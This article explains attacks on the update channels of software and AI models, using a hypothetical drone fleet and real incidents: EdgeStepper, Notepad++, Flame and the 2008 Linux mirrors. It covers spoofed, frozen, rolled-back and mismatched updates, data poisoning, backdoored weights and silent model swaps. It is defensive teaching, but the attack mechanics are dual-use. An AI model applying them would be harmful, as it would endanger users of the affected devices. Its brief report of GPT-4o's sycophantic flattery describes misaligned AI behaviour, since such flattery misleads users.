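# Attacks on the Update Channels of AI Systems, and How to Defend Them

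## What is an update to an AI system, and how does it arrive?

An update is a change that a supplier makes to a system already in use. It may consist of new program code, new settings, new data or, in an AI system, a new version of the model. The update channel is the path an update takes from the computers where the supplier builds it to the server or device that runs it. Suppliers depend on these channels because they keep finding faults after release, when they can no longer reach the machines by hand. Attackers can exploit a channel without breaking into a running system. They can insert a file that changes every machine the channel serves, or block updates so that those machines stay on a version with known faults.

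A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 drones inspects bridges and pylons. Each drone carries an obstacle detector, a small AI model that marks anything in the camera image that the drone must not hit. Version 41 of the detector misses a certain kind of cable, and version 42 fixes this. Short of grounding the fleet, the supplier can deal with the problem only through the update channel. Until a drone is running version 42, it can fly into a cable because of a fault the supplier already knows about.

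Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, took 49 days to get a software fix to its whole fleet. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, covered 1,212 vehicles with software that had let some of them hit chains and gates, without injuries. Waymo released the fix on 7 November 2024, and it reached every vehicle by 26 December. The last collision listed happened on 11 December, during the roll-out, but Waymo did not state which version that car was running. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a faster roll-out, in which a different fix reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

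### The kinds of update

Updates to program code are the familiar kind. Most programs download and use other people's software, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, cites Log4j, a component that had a serious flaw and sat as many as twelve layers of dependencies down in some products. A new release of any such component can change a product even if the product's supplier hasn't written any new code.

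An AI model also has weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. In the drones, the code fetches the picture and does the arithmetic, and the weights determine whether a thin grey line counts as a cable. Versions 41 and 42 could have identical code and differ only in their weights. Suppliers also ship adapters, small sets of add-on weights that specialise a larger model for one task. Google's Chrome browser uses adapters with a language model, Gemini Nano, which can take up to 4 GB of disk space according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the browser checks for a new model whenever it starts and for new adapters every day, downloads the new model in the background, and swaps it in while the browser is running.

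Settings are the quickest thing to change. They include the system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator places ahead of every conversation, and the filters that screen what goes in and out. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, add the rules that route a request to one model or another, the tools a model may use and the documents it may search. They note that current AI rules apply mainly to the weights rather than to settings like these. Modified system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The explanations given were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the other.

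An update can also change the data that a system consults while it works. After one of its cars hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024, Waymo repaired the software and the map separately. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists them as two components, each with its own release date. Data often travels by a faster and less guarded route than code. The security company CrowdStrike released its detection program, including the AI models inside it, in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out detection data separately, as configuration, after an automatic check. On 19 July 2024, a bug in that check let a faulty file through. Windows machines that received the file crashed, and CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident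 Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that the file was "not code". The crashes were caused by a mistake, not an attack, but an attacker choosing between the two routes would also have noticed that the one for data was faster and less guarded.

### The path of one release

To make version 42, the supplier first collects images of the cable that version 41 missed, and people or programs label them. This step is part of the update channel, because anyone who tampers with the images or labels can influence the finished model (data poisoning). Training then repeatedly adjusts the weights until the detector's outputs are close to the labels. Engineers usually write the training program with a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and they often start from a model that somebody else has trained, so version 42 inherits the faults of both.

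At intervals, the training program saves the weights to a file called a checkpoint. Testers run a checkpoint on pictures not used in training and decide whether it is good enough. A checkpoint that passes may still be too big for a drone. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes the usual remedy, quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32, and slightly reduces accuracy. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat the result as a new product that needs its own record of how it was made. They are right to, because a supplier who tested only the 32-bit checkpoint has not tested the file it will ship.

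The finished file goes into the supplier's own storage or onto a model hub, a public store of models such as Hugging Face. Automated systems, together called a build pipeline, then assemble, test, sign and publish the release. They pack the weights together with any new code, sign the package, and place it on download servers with its update metadata, a signed description that gives file names, sizes, version numbers and expiry dates. Each drone fetches the metadata from time to time and compares the version number with its own. Since 42 is higher than 41, it downloads the package, checks the signature and writes the files to its own storage.

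At this point the drone is still flying on version 41. Its behaviour changes only when its program loads the new weights into memory, probably at a restart on the ground. Loading is also risky, because files in some model formats, including those built on Python's pickle, can run code when opened.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two people who each hold a 4 GB model can therefore check whether their copies are identical by comparing 64 characters.

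A hash does not reveal who made the file. An attacker who replaces a file on a download page can replace the hash printed next to it. For this the supplier needs a signature, and with it a pair of keys: a private key, which it guards, and a public key, which anyone may have. Following the steps given by CASC (2016), a body of companies that issue certificates, version 42 would go through this:

1. The supplier's signing system computes the hash of the package.
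2. It computes a signature from that hash and the private key. It signs the hash because public-key methods are inefficient on large files.
3. It bundles the package, the signature and a certificate that contains the public key.
4. The drone computes the hash of the package it has received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

If anyone changes even one weight in transit, the drone will compute a different hash and the check will fail. The attacker cannot create a new valid signature because they do not have the private key.

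The drone also has to know that the public key is really the supplier's. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual arrangement. The signer sends its public key to a certification authority, which confirms the signer's identity and issues a signed certificate linking that identity to the key. To check the authority's signature, the drone needs another key, and the chain of keys ends at a trust anchor, normally a certificate stored in the device from the start. The supplier would install the drones' trust anchor at the factory, and an attacker who could overwrite it could make a drone accept any update.

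When suppliers apply this procedure to software, it is called code signing. It shows only that the file has not changed since signing and who controlled the signing key. If the training data was bad or an intruder was in the build pipeline, the supplier signs the damaged file. Models are also not always signed. The abstract of NIST (2018) includes firmware, operating systems, mobile applications and containers among the things to sign, but not model weights. Hugging Face lets people sign the models they upload, but in 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues found that few did, probably because managing keys is a chore.

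TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption behind web addresses that start with https, lets the drone verify that it has reached the supplier's server and stops anyone in between from reading or altering the traffic. It protects the file only in transit, so if an intruder has already swapped the file on the server, TLS delivers the swapped file intact. A signature stays with the file, even on another company's download server or a memory stick that a technician carries to a drone in the field. A signing key can also be less exposed than a TLS key, because the supplier can keep it on a machine with no network connection, while a web server needs its TLS key at all times. But The Update Framework's *Security*, part of the documentation for an open design for update systems, warns that if a system relies on a single key of either kind, an attacker who compromises that key can compromise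 the whole system.

### What a channel has to provide

The Update Framework defines an update system as secure if it detects the latest updates promptly, downloads the correct files, and causes no harm when it checks for or downloads them. In practice, this requires four properties.

Authenticity means that the update really comes from the supplier. Without it, the drones could install a stranger's detector.

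Integrity means that the files are exactly the ones the supplier released. It also applies to sets of files, because genuine files can be combined wrongly. In Chrome, for example, an adapter works only with its own base model, so every new base model needs a new set of adapters. A device that ended up with last month's adapter on this month's model would have two correctly signed files in a combination nobody had tested.

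Freshness means that the version the drone accepts as the newest is in fact the newest. Signatures alone cannot ensure this, because version 41 still has a valid signature, and so does last month's metadata that lists it as the latest. An attacker can offer the old package to a drone that already has version 42 (a rollback attack), or keep resending the old metadata so that the drone never learns of version 42 (a freeze attack).

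Availability means that the drone can obtain the update at all. Cryptography cannot get a file through a blocked connection, and The Update Framework does not guarantee that a device can always update while an attacker is answering its requests. It aims only for the device to recognise that it may be missing updates. For the supplier, "no update exists" and "no word from the server for three weeks" should therefore be two different messages on the screen. Without this distinction, a drone that is cut off from updates keeps running version 41, passes all its signature checks, and looks healthy.

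### What is different about a model

When a supplier changes ordinary code, a colleague can read the changed lines before release. A reviewer cannot do this with weights, because there are too many of them and no one can predict from the numbers what the model will do. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that observing a model's behavior covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Comparing versions does not help much, because the weights can differ greatly from one version to the next, which is partly why Google sends a complete model with every Chrome update. A second team can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from the same source code and comparing the resulting files. This is difficult with a model because training runs are long and expensive, and engineers often steer them by hand, with steps that no central script records.

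So the supplier has to rely on tests, and a model can pass its tests and still behave badly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations "generally looked good", the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Two days after the roll-out, it eased the problem by changing the system prompt, and then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. This fault was accidental and showed in everyday conversation. Testers and users would be much less likely to notice a backdoor, which is hidden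 behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

Unlike the drones, which hold their own copy of the detector, a hosted model runs on the provider's servers. Customers reach it by name over the internet, so the provider can change which model the name refers to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same across ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek published notes on those releases, but in other cases customers have little information. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one in its published safety evaluation. Only one person did the scoring, so I would not rely on small differences between providers, but Abraham and Bucknall specifically searched for counterexamples before recording that no provider offers such a check.

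Chauvin and colleagues tried to detect such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a single letter to 189 hosted models at ten providers and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 models and seven providers. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might have expected to be more stable. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. None of the 37 changes has a confirmed cause, and the method cannot distinguish new weights from new server software. A customer who noticed one of these changes could not have told whether it was a routine adjustment or the work of an intruder.

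## How can an attacker fake an update?

An update usually passes through equipment that the supplier does not own, such as the customer's router, an internet provider's network or a rented web server. An attacker who controls one of these can answer a device's update request in the supplier's place and send their own file. If the device accepts that file as the supplier's, the attacker has delivered a spoofed update without entering the supplier's build pipeline. Whether this works depends on what the device checks before installing the file.

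### What happens on the way

Suppose one of the inspection drones, still on version 41, looks for a newer detector over a customer's Wi-Fi.

1. The drone looks up the server's address. It knows the download server only by name, so it sends the name to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets back a numerical address. An attacker who controls the router or the provider's DNS server can return the address of their own machine. An ordinary lookup gives the drone no means of recognising a false answer, so the protection has to come at the next step.
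2. The drone connects to the address. If it uses TLS and checks the server's certificate, the attacker's machine cannot prove that it holds the key for the supplier's name, and the drone breaks off. Over plain HTTP, the unencrypted form of web traffic, the drone asks for no proof. TLS doesn't help either if the attacker is inside the supplier's real web server, where the genuine key is in use.
3. The drone fetches the update metadata. The attacker's copy announces a version 43 and gives a download address that the attacker has chosen. A signature on the metadata stops this, provided the supplier keeps the signing key somewhere other than the web server.
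4. The drone downloads the package. The attacker sends a file of their own, and a signature check on the package exposes it.
5. The drone installs the package. From here on, whatever the attacker put in the file runs with the same rights as a real update.

A sound signature check on the package works no matter which part of the route the attacker controls. To get a fake update past it, an attacker would have to steal the signing key or find a weakness in the cryptography or the certificates.

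### EdgeStepper: false answers from a router

PlushDaemon is an espionage group that the security company ESET describes as aligned with China and active since at least 2018. It mainly gets into targets' computers by hijacking the updates of ordinary programs. The group first breaks into a router or other network device that the target is likely to use, probably through a software flaw or a weak or default administrator password. It then installs a tool there that ESET named EdgeStepper.

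EdgeStepper forwards every DNS query from the network to a server that the group controls. If the name in the query belongs to an update service, the server replies with the address of a machine that ESET calls the hijacking node. In some cases the server and the hijacking node are the same machine.

ESET traced the process in most detail with Sogou Pinyin, a program for typing Chinese characters. When Sogou Pinyin checks for updates, it reaches the hijacking node over plain HTTP and receives an instruction to download a file from an address in Sogou's own domain. EdgeStepper also diverts the lookup of that domain, and the node delivers a small malicious program. This program downloads another, which installs SlowStepper, the group's spying tool. The requests for the update itself name real Sogou servers, so an administrator who reads only those web addresses in a log would see nothing odd.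 The IP addresses would reveal the attack, but only to someone who knew which ones to expect.

Since 2019, ESET has identified victims of PlushDaemon in the United States (2019), Taiwan (2021 and 2024), mainland China (2021 to 2024), Hong Kong and New Zealand (2023), and Cambodia (2025). They include a university in Beijing, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, and the Cambodian branch of a Japanese manufacturer. ESET does not say how many victims there were or how long each intrusion lasted, and it can see only machines that report to it. PlushDaemon hijacked the updates of many other popular Chinese programs in similar ways.

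The updater used plain HTTP, which does not authenticate the server. ESET does not discuss signatures, but Sogou Pinyin loaded a file that Sogou had not made, so any signature check on the download was either absent or ineffective. Sogou could not secure its users' routers, but it could have protected users by making the updater verify a certificate or a signature. A hostile router could then, at worst, block the update.

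### Notepad++: a break-in at the web host

TLS alone would not have protected users of Notepad++, a free Windows text editor popular with programmers. Its updater, WinGUp, got its instructions from the project's website, which ran on a shared hosting server. In 2025, attackers broke into that server and sent selected users to malicious installers.

The Notepad++ project's statement of 2 February 2026, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), dates the start of the attack to June 2025. According to the hosting company, the attackers lost access to the server on 2 September, when scheduled maintenance replaced its kernel and firmware. They kept credentials for the company's internal services until 2 December and could have used them to continue diverting update requests. Security experts who worked on the case believe the attack stopped on 10 November.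 Don Ho, who maintains Notepad++, gave the whole period as June to 2 December. Exactly how the attackers redirected the traffic was still under investigation when he published the statement.

Outsiders observed malicious updates over a shorter period. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026), which draws on records from the security company's own products, dates the first to late July 2025 and reports none after October, with a pause from early August to mid-September. The attackers targeted about a dozen machines belonging to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT service provider in Vietnam. The security company Rapid7 attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to Lotus Blossom, an espionage group aligned with the Chinese state.

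The update address in the hosting company's letter begins with https, but the attackers were inside the company that ran the server. The project later disabled two insecure TLS options in the updater, so the encryption may also have been weaker than the address suggests.

Checking signatures could have stopped the attack at two points. The updater first received an XML metadata file containing the new installer's download address. It did not verify a signature on this file, so the attackers could replace the project's GitHub address with their own. It then ran the installer without verifying its signature either. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) records both omissions for versions before 8.8.9. The project was signing its installers by then, from version 8.8.7 with a certificate from the certification authority GlobalSign, according to the version 8.8.9 notice (Notepad++, 2025). These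 signatures gave no protection during automatic updates because the updater did not check them.

The repair took several releases, whose dates come mainly from Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise* (2026):

- Version 8.8.8, on 18 November 2025, began the work on the download address, so that the updater would fetch installers only from the project's place on GitHub.
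- Version 8.8.9, on 9 December 2025, made the updater verify the installer's certificate and signature and abort if either check fails.
- Version 8.9, on 27 December 2025, added a log of failed checks, which Notepad++ (2025) asks users to consult and report.
- Version 8.9.2, in mid-February 2026, made the updater verify a signature on the XML file too.

ThaiCERT's *Notepad++ Enhances Update Security with “Double-Lock” Mechanism to Mitigate Supply Chain Threats* (2026) describes the result as two layers of verification, one for the installer from GitHub and one for the XML file from the project's own domain. Ho called the new process "effectively unexploitable", which seems fair if the attacker controls only the web host, since neither a false address nor a false installer would now pass. The claim is too strong in general, because anyone who stole the signing keys could still produce files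 that pass.

The fix also had to reach people whose updaters were unsafe. An old copy of WinGUp would have downloaded the new version through the same unchecked process that the attackers had exploited, so Ho advised users to download and install version 8.9.1 manually. A drone operator with an unsafe updater would have to send technicians to update the drones from memory sticks.

### Flame: a forged certificate

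Windows Update verified signatures in 2012, but researchers discovered that year that a spying program called Flame was spreading through it. Kaspersky's *The Flame* describes a tool that recorded conversations through the microphone, took screenshots and collected documents, mainly in the Middle East, including Iran, Israel, Lebanon and Syria. Its victims included individuals, state-related organisations and educational institutions. Kaspersky concluded that a state had sponsored it but found no evidence of which one. It estimated that there were probably thousands of victims, while the BBC's *Flame* reported over 600 specific targets.

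Flame used fake updates to spread from one infected machine to others on the same network. Many Windows computers were set to search the local network for a proxy, a machine that relays web traffic. Kaspersky's *‘Gadget’ in the middle* (2012) explains that the infected machine offered itself as the proxy for Windows Update. When a neighbouring computer looked for updates, the infected machine sent back a fake one, described as letting the user display gadgets on the desktop. Fully patched Windows 7 computers installed it. Kaspersky's *Flame* shows that the attackers sent victims a mix of their own files and others that seem to be genuine Microsoft ones.

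Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2718704* (Reavey, 2012) explained that an attacker on the route also needed an unauthorised certificate, because Windows trusted an update package only if it was signed with a Microsoft certificate. The attackers exploited a minor service that issued certificates to business customers for managing Terminal Server licences, which cover remote work on a shared server. These certificates led back to the same Microsoft root as the company's software. On versions of Windows before Vista, they could sign code unaltered, although Microsoft had never meant them to.

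The licensing certificates failed on Windows Vista and later versions. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) traces this to a field marked "critical", which meant that Windows had to reject the certificate if it could not process the field. The newer versions could not process it, so the attackers needed a certificate that lacked the field but had a valid Microsoft signature.

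The attackers forged the certificate by exploiting MD5, an old hash function that the licensing service still used. A certification authority signs only the hash of a certificate, so its signature is also valid for any other certificate with the same hash. Researchers had learned how to produce such pairs for MD5, but not for SHA-256. The attackers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, an innocent one that the licensing service would sign and a forged one without the critical field. After the service signed the innocent certificate, they copied the signature onto the forged one.

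The innocent certificate had to match what the service would sign bit for bit, so the attackers had to predict its serial number and validity period. This was feasible because the service used known validity periods and predictable serial numbers. The attackers could request some certificates, look for the pattern in their serial numbers, and estimate the next one. The forged certificate was valid from 19 February 2010 to 19 February 2012.

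Microsoft had plenty of warning about MD5. *Technical Background of the Flame Collision Attack* (Stevens, 2012) recounts that researchers first produced two inputs with the same MD5 hash in 2004. Stevens and his colleagues developed the more flexible kind of collision needed to forge certificates in 2007, and used it to create a false certification authority in 2008. This persuaded Microsoft to bar MD5-based signatures for certification authorities from 15 January 2009. But it overlooked its own licensing service, which the attackers apparently used for their forgery about thirteen months later. Stevens examined the forged certificate and found that they had used a new variant of the attack instead of his published method. He thought the variant must have taken world-class cryptanalysts to design. He also pointed out that any knowledgeable attacker could have tried the same thing after his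 group released its program in June 2009.

The earliest malicious file that Kaspersky lists has a signature dated 28 December 2010. Microsoft withdrew trust from the certificates on 3 June 2012, more than 17 months later. It invalidated the forgeries along with every certificate authority that the licensing service had used. New licensing certificates lead to a separate root that Windows computers do not trust, and nobody can use them to sign code. Microsoft also strengthened Windows Update.

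MD5 is an old problem, but suppliers can still repeat the other mistake of letting a certificate issued for one purpose be used for another. In the drone fleet, the updater should accept only updates signed with the key that the supplier reserves for detector releases. If it accepts anything signed with a certificate from the supplier, the safety of every drone depends on the company's least guarded certificate service.

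### Why most people see nothing

All three groups chose their victims, which helped hide their activity. Flame's operators could give it a list of network addresses and have it answer only those. They also seem to have infected a few dozen machines at a time, examined the data, and removed Flame from computers that did not interest them. EdgeStepper affects only people who use the router or other device it runs on. In the Notepad++ case, the hosting company found no sign that the attackers had targeted any other customer on the shared server, and most of the editor's users received the real installer.

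If an attacker sends a fake update to only a few computers, a supplier who tests its own channel will download the correct file. So will a security researcher who hears a rumour and tries the update at home, and the hash of that file will match the published one. Kaspersky found that attackers used one download address for malicious Notepad++ updates from late July 2025, but nobody submitted the address to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, until late September. A fake update that goes to a dozen computers and leaves them working is much harder to notice than CrowdStrike's faulty file, which caused crashes.

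Early counts of victims are therefore likely to be too low. Each investigator of the Notepad++ attack could see only part of the campaign. In December 2025, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three affected organisations, and those he had spoken to had interests in East Asia. Kaspersky later reported victims in Latin America and Australia. Help Net Security reported that Palo Alto Networks, another security company, then found that organisations in the United States and Europe had also received malicious updates.

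When a device refuses a bad update, the supplier should collect the evidence of an attack. Notepad++ 8.9 logs failed checks on the user's computer, so the project learns of one only if the user finds the log and reports it. A drone could message the supplier whenever a signature fails, preferably over a different connection, because an attacker who controls the update's connection can also block the message. A transparency log helps with attacks that a signature check would miss, since it lets a device verify that everybody else can see the release it received.

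### Fake weights on the same route

The attackers in these three cases wanted to spy on the computers' users, so they delivered programs. The cases therefore aren't evidence that anyone has swapped a model's weights in transit, but they don't suggest that doing so would be difficult either. A router can divert a request for a detector as easily as a request for a text editor, and the five steps are the same whatever the package contains.

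A fake detector would let an attacker change what a drone treats as an obstacle. This differs from what PlushDaemon gained, because altered weights do not by themselves give anyone remote control of the drone, although a model file in a format that can run code when opened might. Such a change could be what a saboteur wants, but it is of little use to a spy, which may be one reason why the known groups sent programs.

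The victim would also be less likely to notice altered weights than malicious code. Kaspersky's products blocked the malicious Notepad++ installers they encountered, and those installers did things that security software can look for, such as collecting system details and contacting unfamiliar servers. A drone with altered weights does the same arithmetic on different numbers, and those numbers contain no suspicious program for a malware scanner to find. The check before installation therefore matters even more for weights than for code.

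Suppliers can easily miss that check because weights often travel separately from the program that uses them, as they do in Chrome. A supplier might sign its program but let it fetch a model from a web address without verifying the download. An attacker could then substitute their own weights and control the program's behavior while its signature remained valid. To prevent this, the supplier has to list every file the device fetches after installation, including models, adapters, settings and maps, and make the device verify each one before loading it.

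## How can an attacker block or reverse an update?

A device that properly checks signatures will refuse a file made by an attacker, but the attacker may not need to make one. Suppose a saboteur wants the inspection drones to hit the cable that version 41 fails to detect. The saboteur only has to keep the drones on version 41 or return them to it, and the supplier has already made and signed that version.

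The Update Framework and the Uptane Standard, an open design for updating software in cars and trucks, both list attacks of this sort. The lists show which attacks are possible but not how often they happen. Uptane ranks blocking an update as less severe than making parts of the vehicle fail or taking control of it. That ranking is too mild for the drones, because if a blocked update leaves a detector overlooking cables, an essential part has already failed.

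Reading the contents of an update, the least severe goal in the ranking, can help an attacker block one. By comparing the old version with the new one, the attacker may find out which flaw the update fixes. With a model, they would learn little from the numbers themselves, but they could run both detectors on the same pictures and look for those where the answers differ.

### Freezing a drone on version 41

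Before version 42 came out, the supplier's server gave every drone the same signed metadata, which listed version 41 as the newest. Anyone on the route could keep a copy. Suppose an attacker did so, controls the Wi-Fi router at a customer's site, and knows that the drones fetch their metadata over plain HTTP. Once version 42 is out, a freeze attack goes like this:

1. A drone asks for the latest metadata.
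2. The router answers with the old copy.
3. The drone checks the signature. It is valid, because the supplier really did sign these bytes and nobody has changed them.
4. The drone compares the version number in the metadata, 41, with its own, which is also 41. It finds nothing to install.
5. The drone reports that it is up to date and takes off with a detector that misses the cable.

The attacker can repeat this at every check, although an expiry date inside the metadata would limit how long the old copy works.

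TLS would stop an attacker who controls the router, but not one who runs the download server. The attacker's position also determines how many drones they can freeze. An attacker on the router can freeze only the drones at that site, and a drone that next checks for updates from another network will get version 42. An attacker on the download server can freeze every drone that relies on it. The supplier may be slow to notice either attack. Waymo needed 49 days to get one fix to all its cars with nobody obstructing it, so a few drones still reporting version 41 after a month would look like a normal delay.

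### Going back and jumping ahead

In a rollback attack, the drone already has version 42, and the attacker sends it the old metadata with the version 41 package. Both signatures are valid. If the drone installs whatever version the metadata lists as current, it goes back to version 41 and starts missing the cable again.

A drone that refuses any version number lower than its own is safe from this only while it has a record of version 42. A drone fresh from the factory, or one that a technician has just reset, has no record to compare an update against. The rule also has to cover the detector's weights, because if the drone tracks only its program's version, an attacker can restore the old weights without changing the number the drone checks. Suppliers sometimes need to return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so they tend to want an exception to the rule, which an attacker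 can then try to use.

A fast-forward attack exploits the rule against rollbacks. The attacker raises the version numbers in the metadata far above the real ones, say to 9,000,000. When the supplier later releases version 43, the drone rejects it as a rollback and keeps running the software it already has. According to The Update Framework, if the format has a maximum version number, the attacker can use one so high that no later release will ever match it.

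A fast-forward attack requires something close to forgery. The attacker has to change the metadata, and a drone that checks signatures will accept the change only if the attacker has a key that signs it. But the attacker may need the key only briefly, because even after the supplier replaces it, the drones will keep refusing genuine updates until somebody resets the version number they have stored.

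### Dropped, slow and endless downloads

The simplest method is to block the traffic, which Uptane lists as a drop-request attack. No update arrives, so there is no signature to check, and the drone keeps its old version. The attacker can do this on the network or inside the machine. In a car, a hacked control unit could hold back messages meant for another unit. In a drone, the attacker might use the radio unit that passes files to the computer running the detector.

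In a slow retrieval attack, the download starts normally but doesn't finish in time to be useful. The attacker lets through just enough data to keep the connection from timing out, so the transfer appears to be working at both ends. The drone doesn't reach the signature check, which comes at the end of the download. Models are good targets because their files are large. At one kilobyte a second, a 4 GB model takes about 46 days to arrive, and by then the supplier may have released another.

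In an endless data attack, the attacker answers an update request with a stream of data that never stops. A drone that waits for the complete file before checking it will run out of storage or memory first. It may then have no room for the real package, or stop working. If the signed metadata gives the file's size, a device can protect itself fairly easily by stopping any download that exceeds that size.

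Blocking an update is harder to prevent. In *Systematic threat assessment and security testing of automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates* (2022), Mahmood, Nguyen and Shaikh attacked Uptane's reference implementation, the sample software that accompanies the design. It withstood many of their attacks, but some results suggested it was vulnerable to denial of service and eavesdropping. Because they tested sample software rather than a manufacturer's product, the results are weak evidence about any particular car.

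### Genuine files in the wrong combination

Some releases consist of several files that only work together. Suppose version 42 includes a new camera program and new weights. The old program gave the detector each pixel's brightness as a number from 0 to 255, the new one uses a scale from 0 to 1, and the supplier retrained the weights to match.

In a partial bundle attack, the attacker lets the new camera program through and blocks the new weights. Every file the drone installs has a valid signature. But the old weights now receive pixel values 255 times smaller than those they were trained on, so every picture looks almost black to the detector, and it may miss far more than one type of cable.

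In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker assembles the set from files in several releases, such as weights from one month and a map from another. This gives the attacker more choice, because any file the supplier has ever signed may be useful. The drone cannot detect the attack by checking each file's signature separately. It needs a signed list of the files that belong together, and must check the whole set against that list before loading anything.

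AI systems seem especially exposed to these two attacks because many of their parts arrive separately. A mismatch between ordinary programs often causes an error or a crash, but a model that receives the wrong kind of input usually still returns an answer.

### The mirrors of 2008

Linux systems get most of their software through a package manager, a program that downloads and installs packages with full rights over the computer. To save money, most popular versions of Linux (distributions) let outside organisations run mirrors, which are servers with copies of the official files. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) tested how easily an attacker could become a mirror operator.

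Researchers at the University of Arizona invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, with a website and a fictitious administrator named Jeremy Martin, and rented a server for $200 a month. They copied the files from existing mirrors and told five distributions (Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE) that a new mirror was available. All five added it to their official lists. According to their July 2008 summary, *Attacks on Package Managers*, thousands of clients contacted the mirrors, including military and government computers.

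The researchers served only correct and current files, but they worked out what a malicious mirror could have sent. It would not have had the distributions' signing keys, but it could have attacked without them, because package managers still accepted a signed package after someone had found a flaw in it. All ten package managers they examined were vulnerable to freeze attacks and endless data attacks. When YUM received a list of unlimited length, it filled the disk, quit without an error message and left the file there.

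What a mirror could do with older files depended on what the distribution signed. Three package managers, including Debian's APT, could check a signature on the top-level list of files but did not check whether the list was older than the last one they had received. A mirror could therefore give a computer last year's list even after the computer had received the current one. Most package managers would not replace an installed package with an older version, so the old list was harmful when someone installed a program for the first time. YUM and another package manager, urpmi, relied on signatures on the packages and did not protect the lists, so a mirror could falsely list an old, flawed package as a requirement of whatever the user wanted, and the computer would install both.

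Cappos and colleagues logged 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror to estimate the damage. They concluded that an attacker with a mirror costing $50 a week could compromise between 150 and 1,500 clients a week. This figure is rough, because for their main comparison they assumed that the attacker could exploit 25 outdated package versions chosen at random, whereas a real attacker would look for flaws in popular packages and reach more people. On the other hand, they ignored the distributions' own precautions, and they could not tell first installations from updates, which inflates the estimate for some package managers. A package manager that signed its top-level list and blocked both old and frozen lists would have had no compromised clients.

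Some of the precautions were weak. Several distributions automatically checked that their mirrors were current, but an attacker could recognise the checking server and send it current files while sending everyone else old ones. Fedora let a mirror's administrator claim a range of internet addresses, which would have made it easy to target one organisation. Debian and Ubuntu delivered security fixes from their own servers, which helped. But if those servers were down, an attacker's mirror could replay old security files, and popular tools for finding a faster mirror removed the security servers from users' settings.

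The researchers reported the problems to the distributions. Samuel and Cappos (2009), in *Package managers still vulnerable*, found that most major distributions had begun to fix them, but that some of the most popular still did not fully protect their users. These particular weaknesses date from 2008, but a supplier that rents download servers around the world for its drones is in much the same position as those distributions. It should assume that whoever runs a server can choose which signed version to send.

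### A known flaw and a model that ages

The University of Arizona summary describes how a freeze attack could preserve a known security flaw in an earlier Debian version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption component. A mirror could keep computers on that version by repeating the old list. Such a flaw is present from the day of release and does not grow, but it becomes more dangerous as more people learn about it, especially once the fix is public. Version 41 has a flaw of this type, since it misses the cable.

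AI models can also become less accurate without changing. A detector learns from examples collected up to a certain date, and the things it has to recognise may change afterwards, which researchers call concept drift. A supplier deals with this by retraining the model on recent examples and sending out new weights. If an attacker blocks those updates, the detector becomes less accurate even if it had no known flaw at the start.

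Most of the measurements come from malware detectors, where malware developers cause drift by changing their code to evade detection. *Trident* (2026) describes developers who submit early versions of their malware to public scanning services and revise it until no scanner detects it. These results therefore probably show faster decay than a supplier of obstacle detectors should expect.

### How much accuracy detectors lose

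Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *TESSERACT* that the usual test of malware detectors had hidden the problem from researchers. That test mixed apps from different years, so a detector could learn from malware newer than the malware it then had to find. The team took 129,728 Android apps, trained three detectors on those from 2014 and tested them on those from 2015 and 2016. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. One detector, Drebin, scored 0.91 in the usual test and 0.58 when it was trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. The other two averaged 0.32 and 0.64 over the two test years.

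Drebin did better than the 0.64 detector in the first few months and worse after that. The best model on release day may therefore not be the best two years later, so a supplier that expects some devices to go long without updates should compare models on data from well after the training period.

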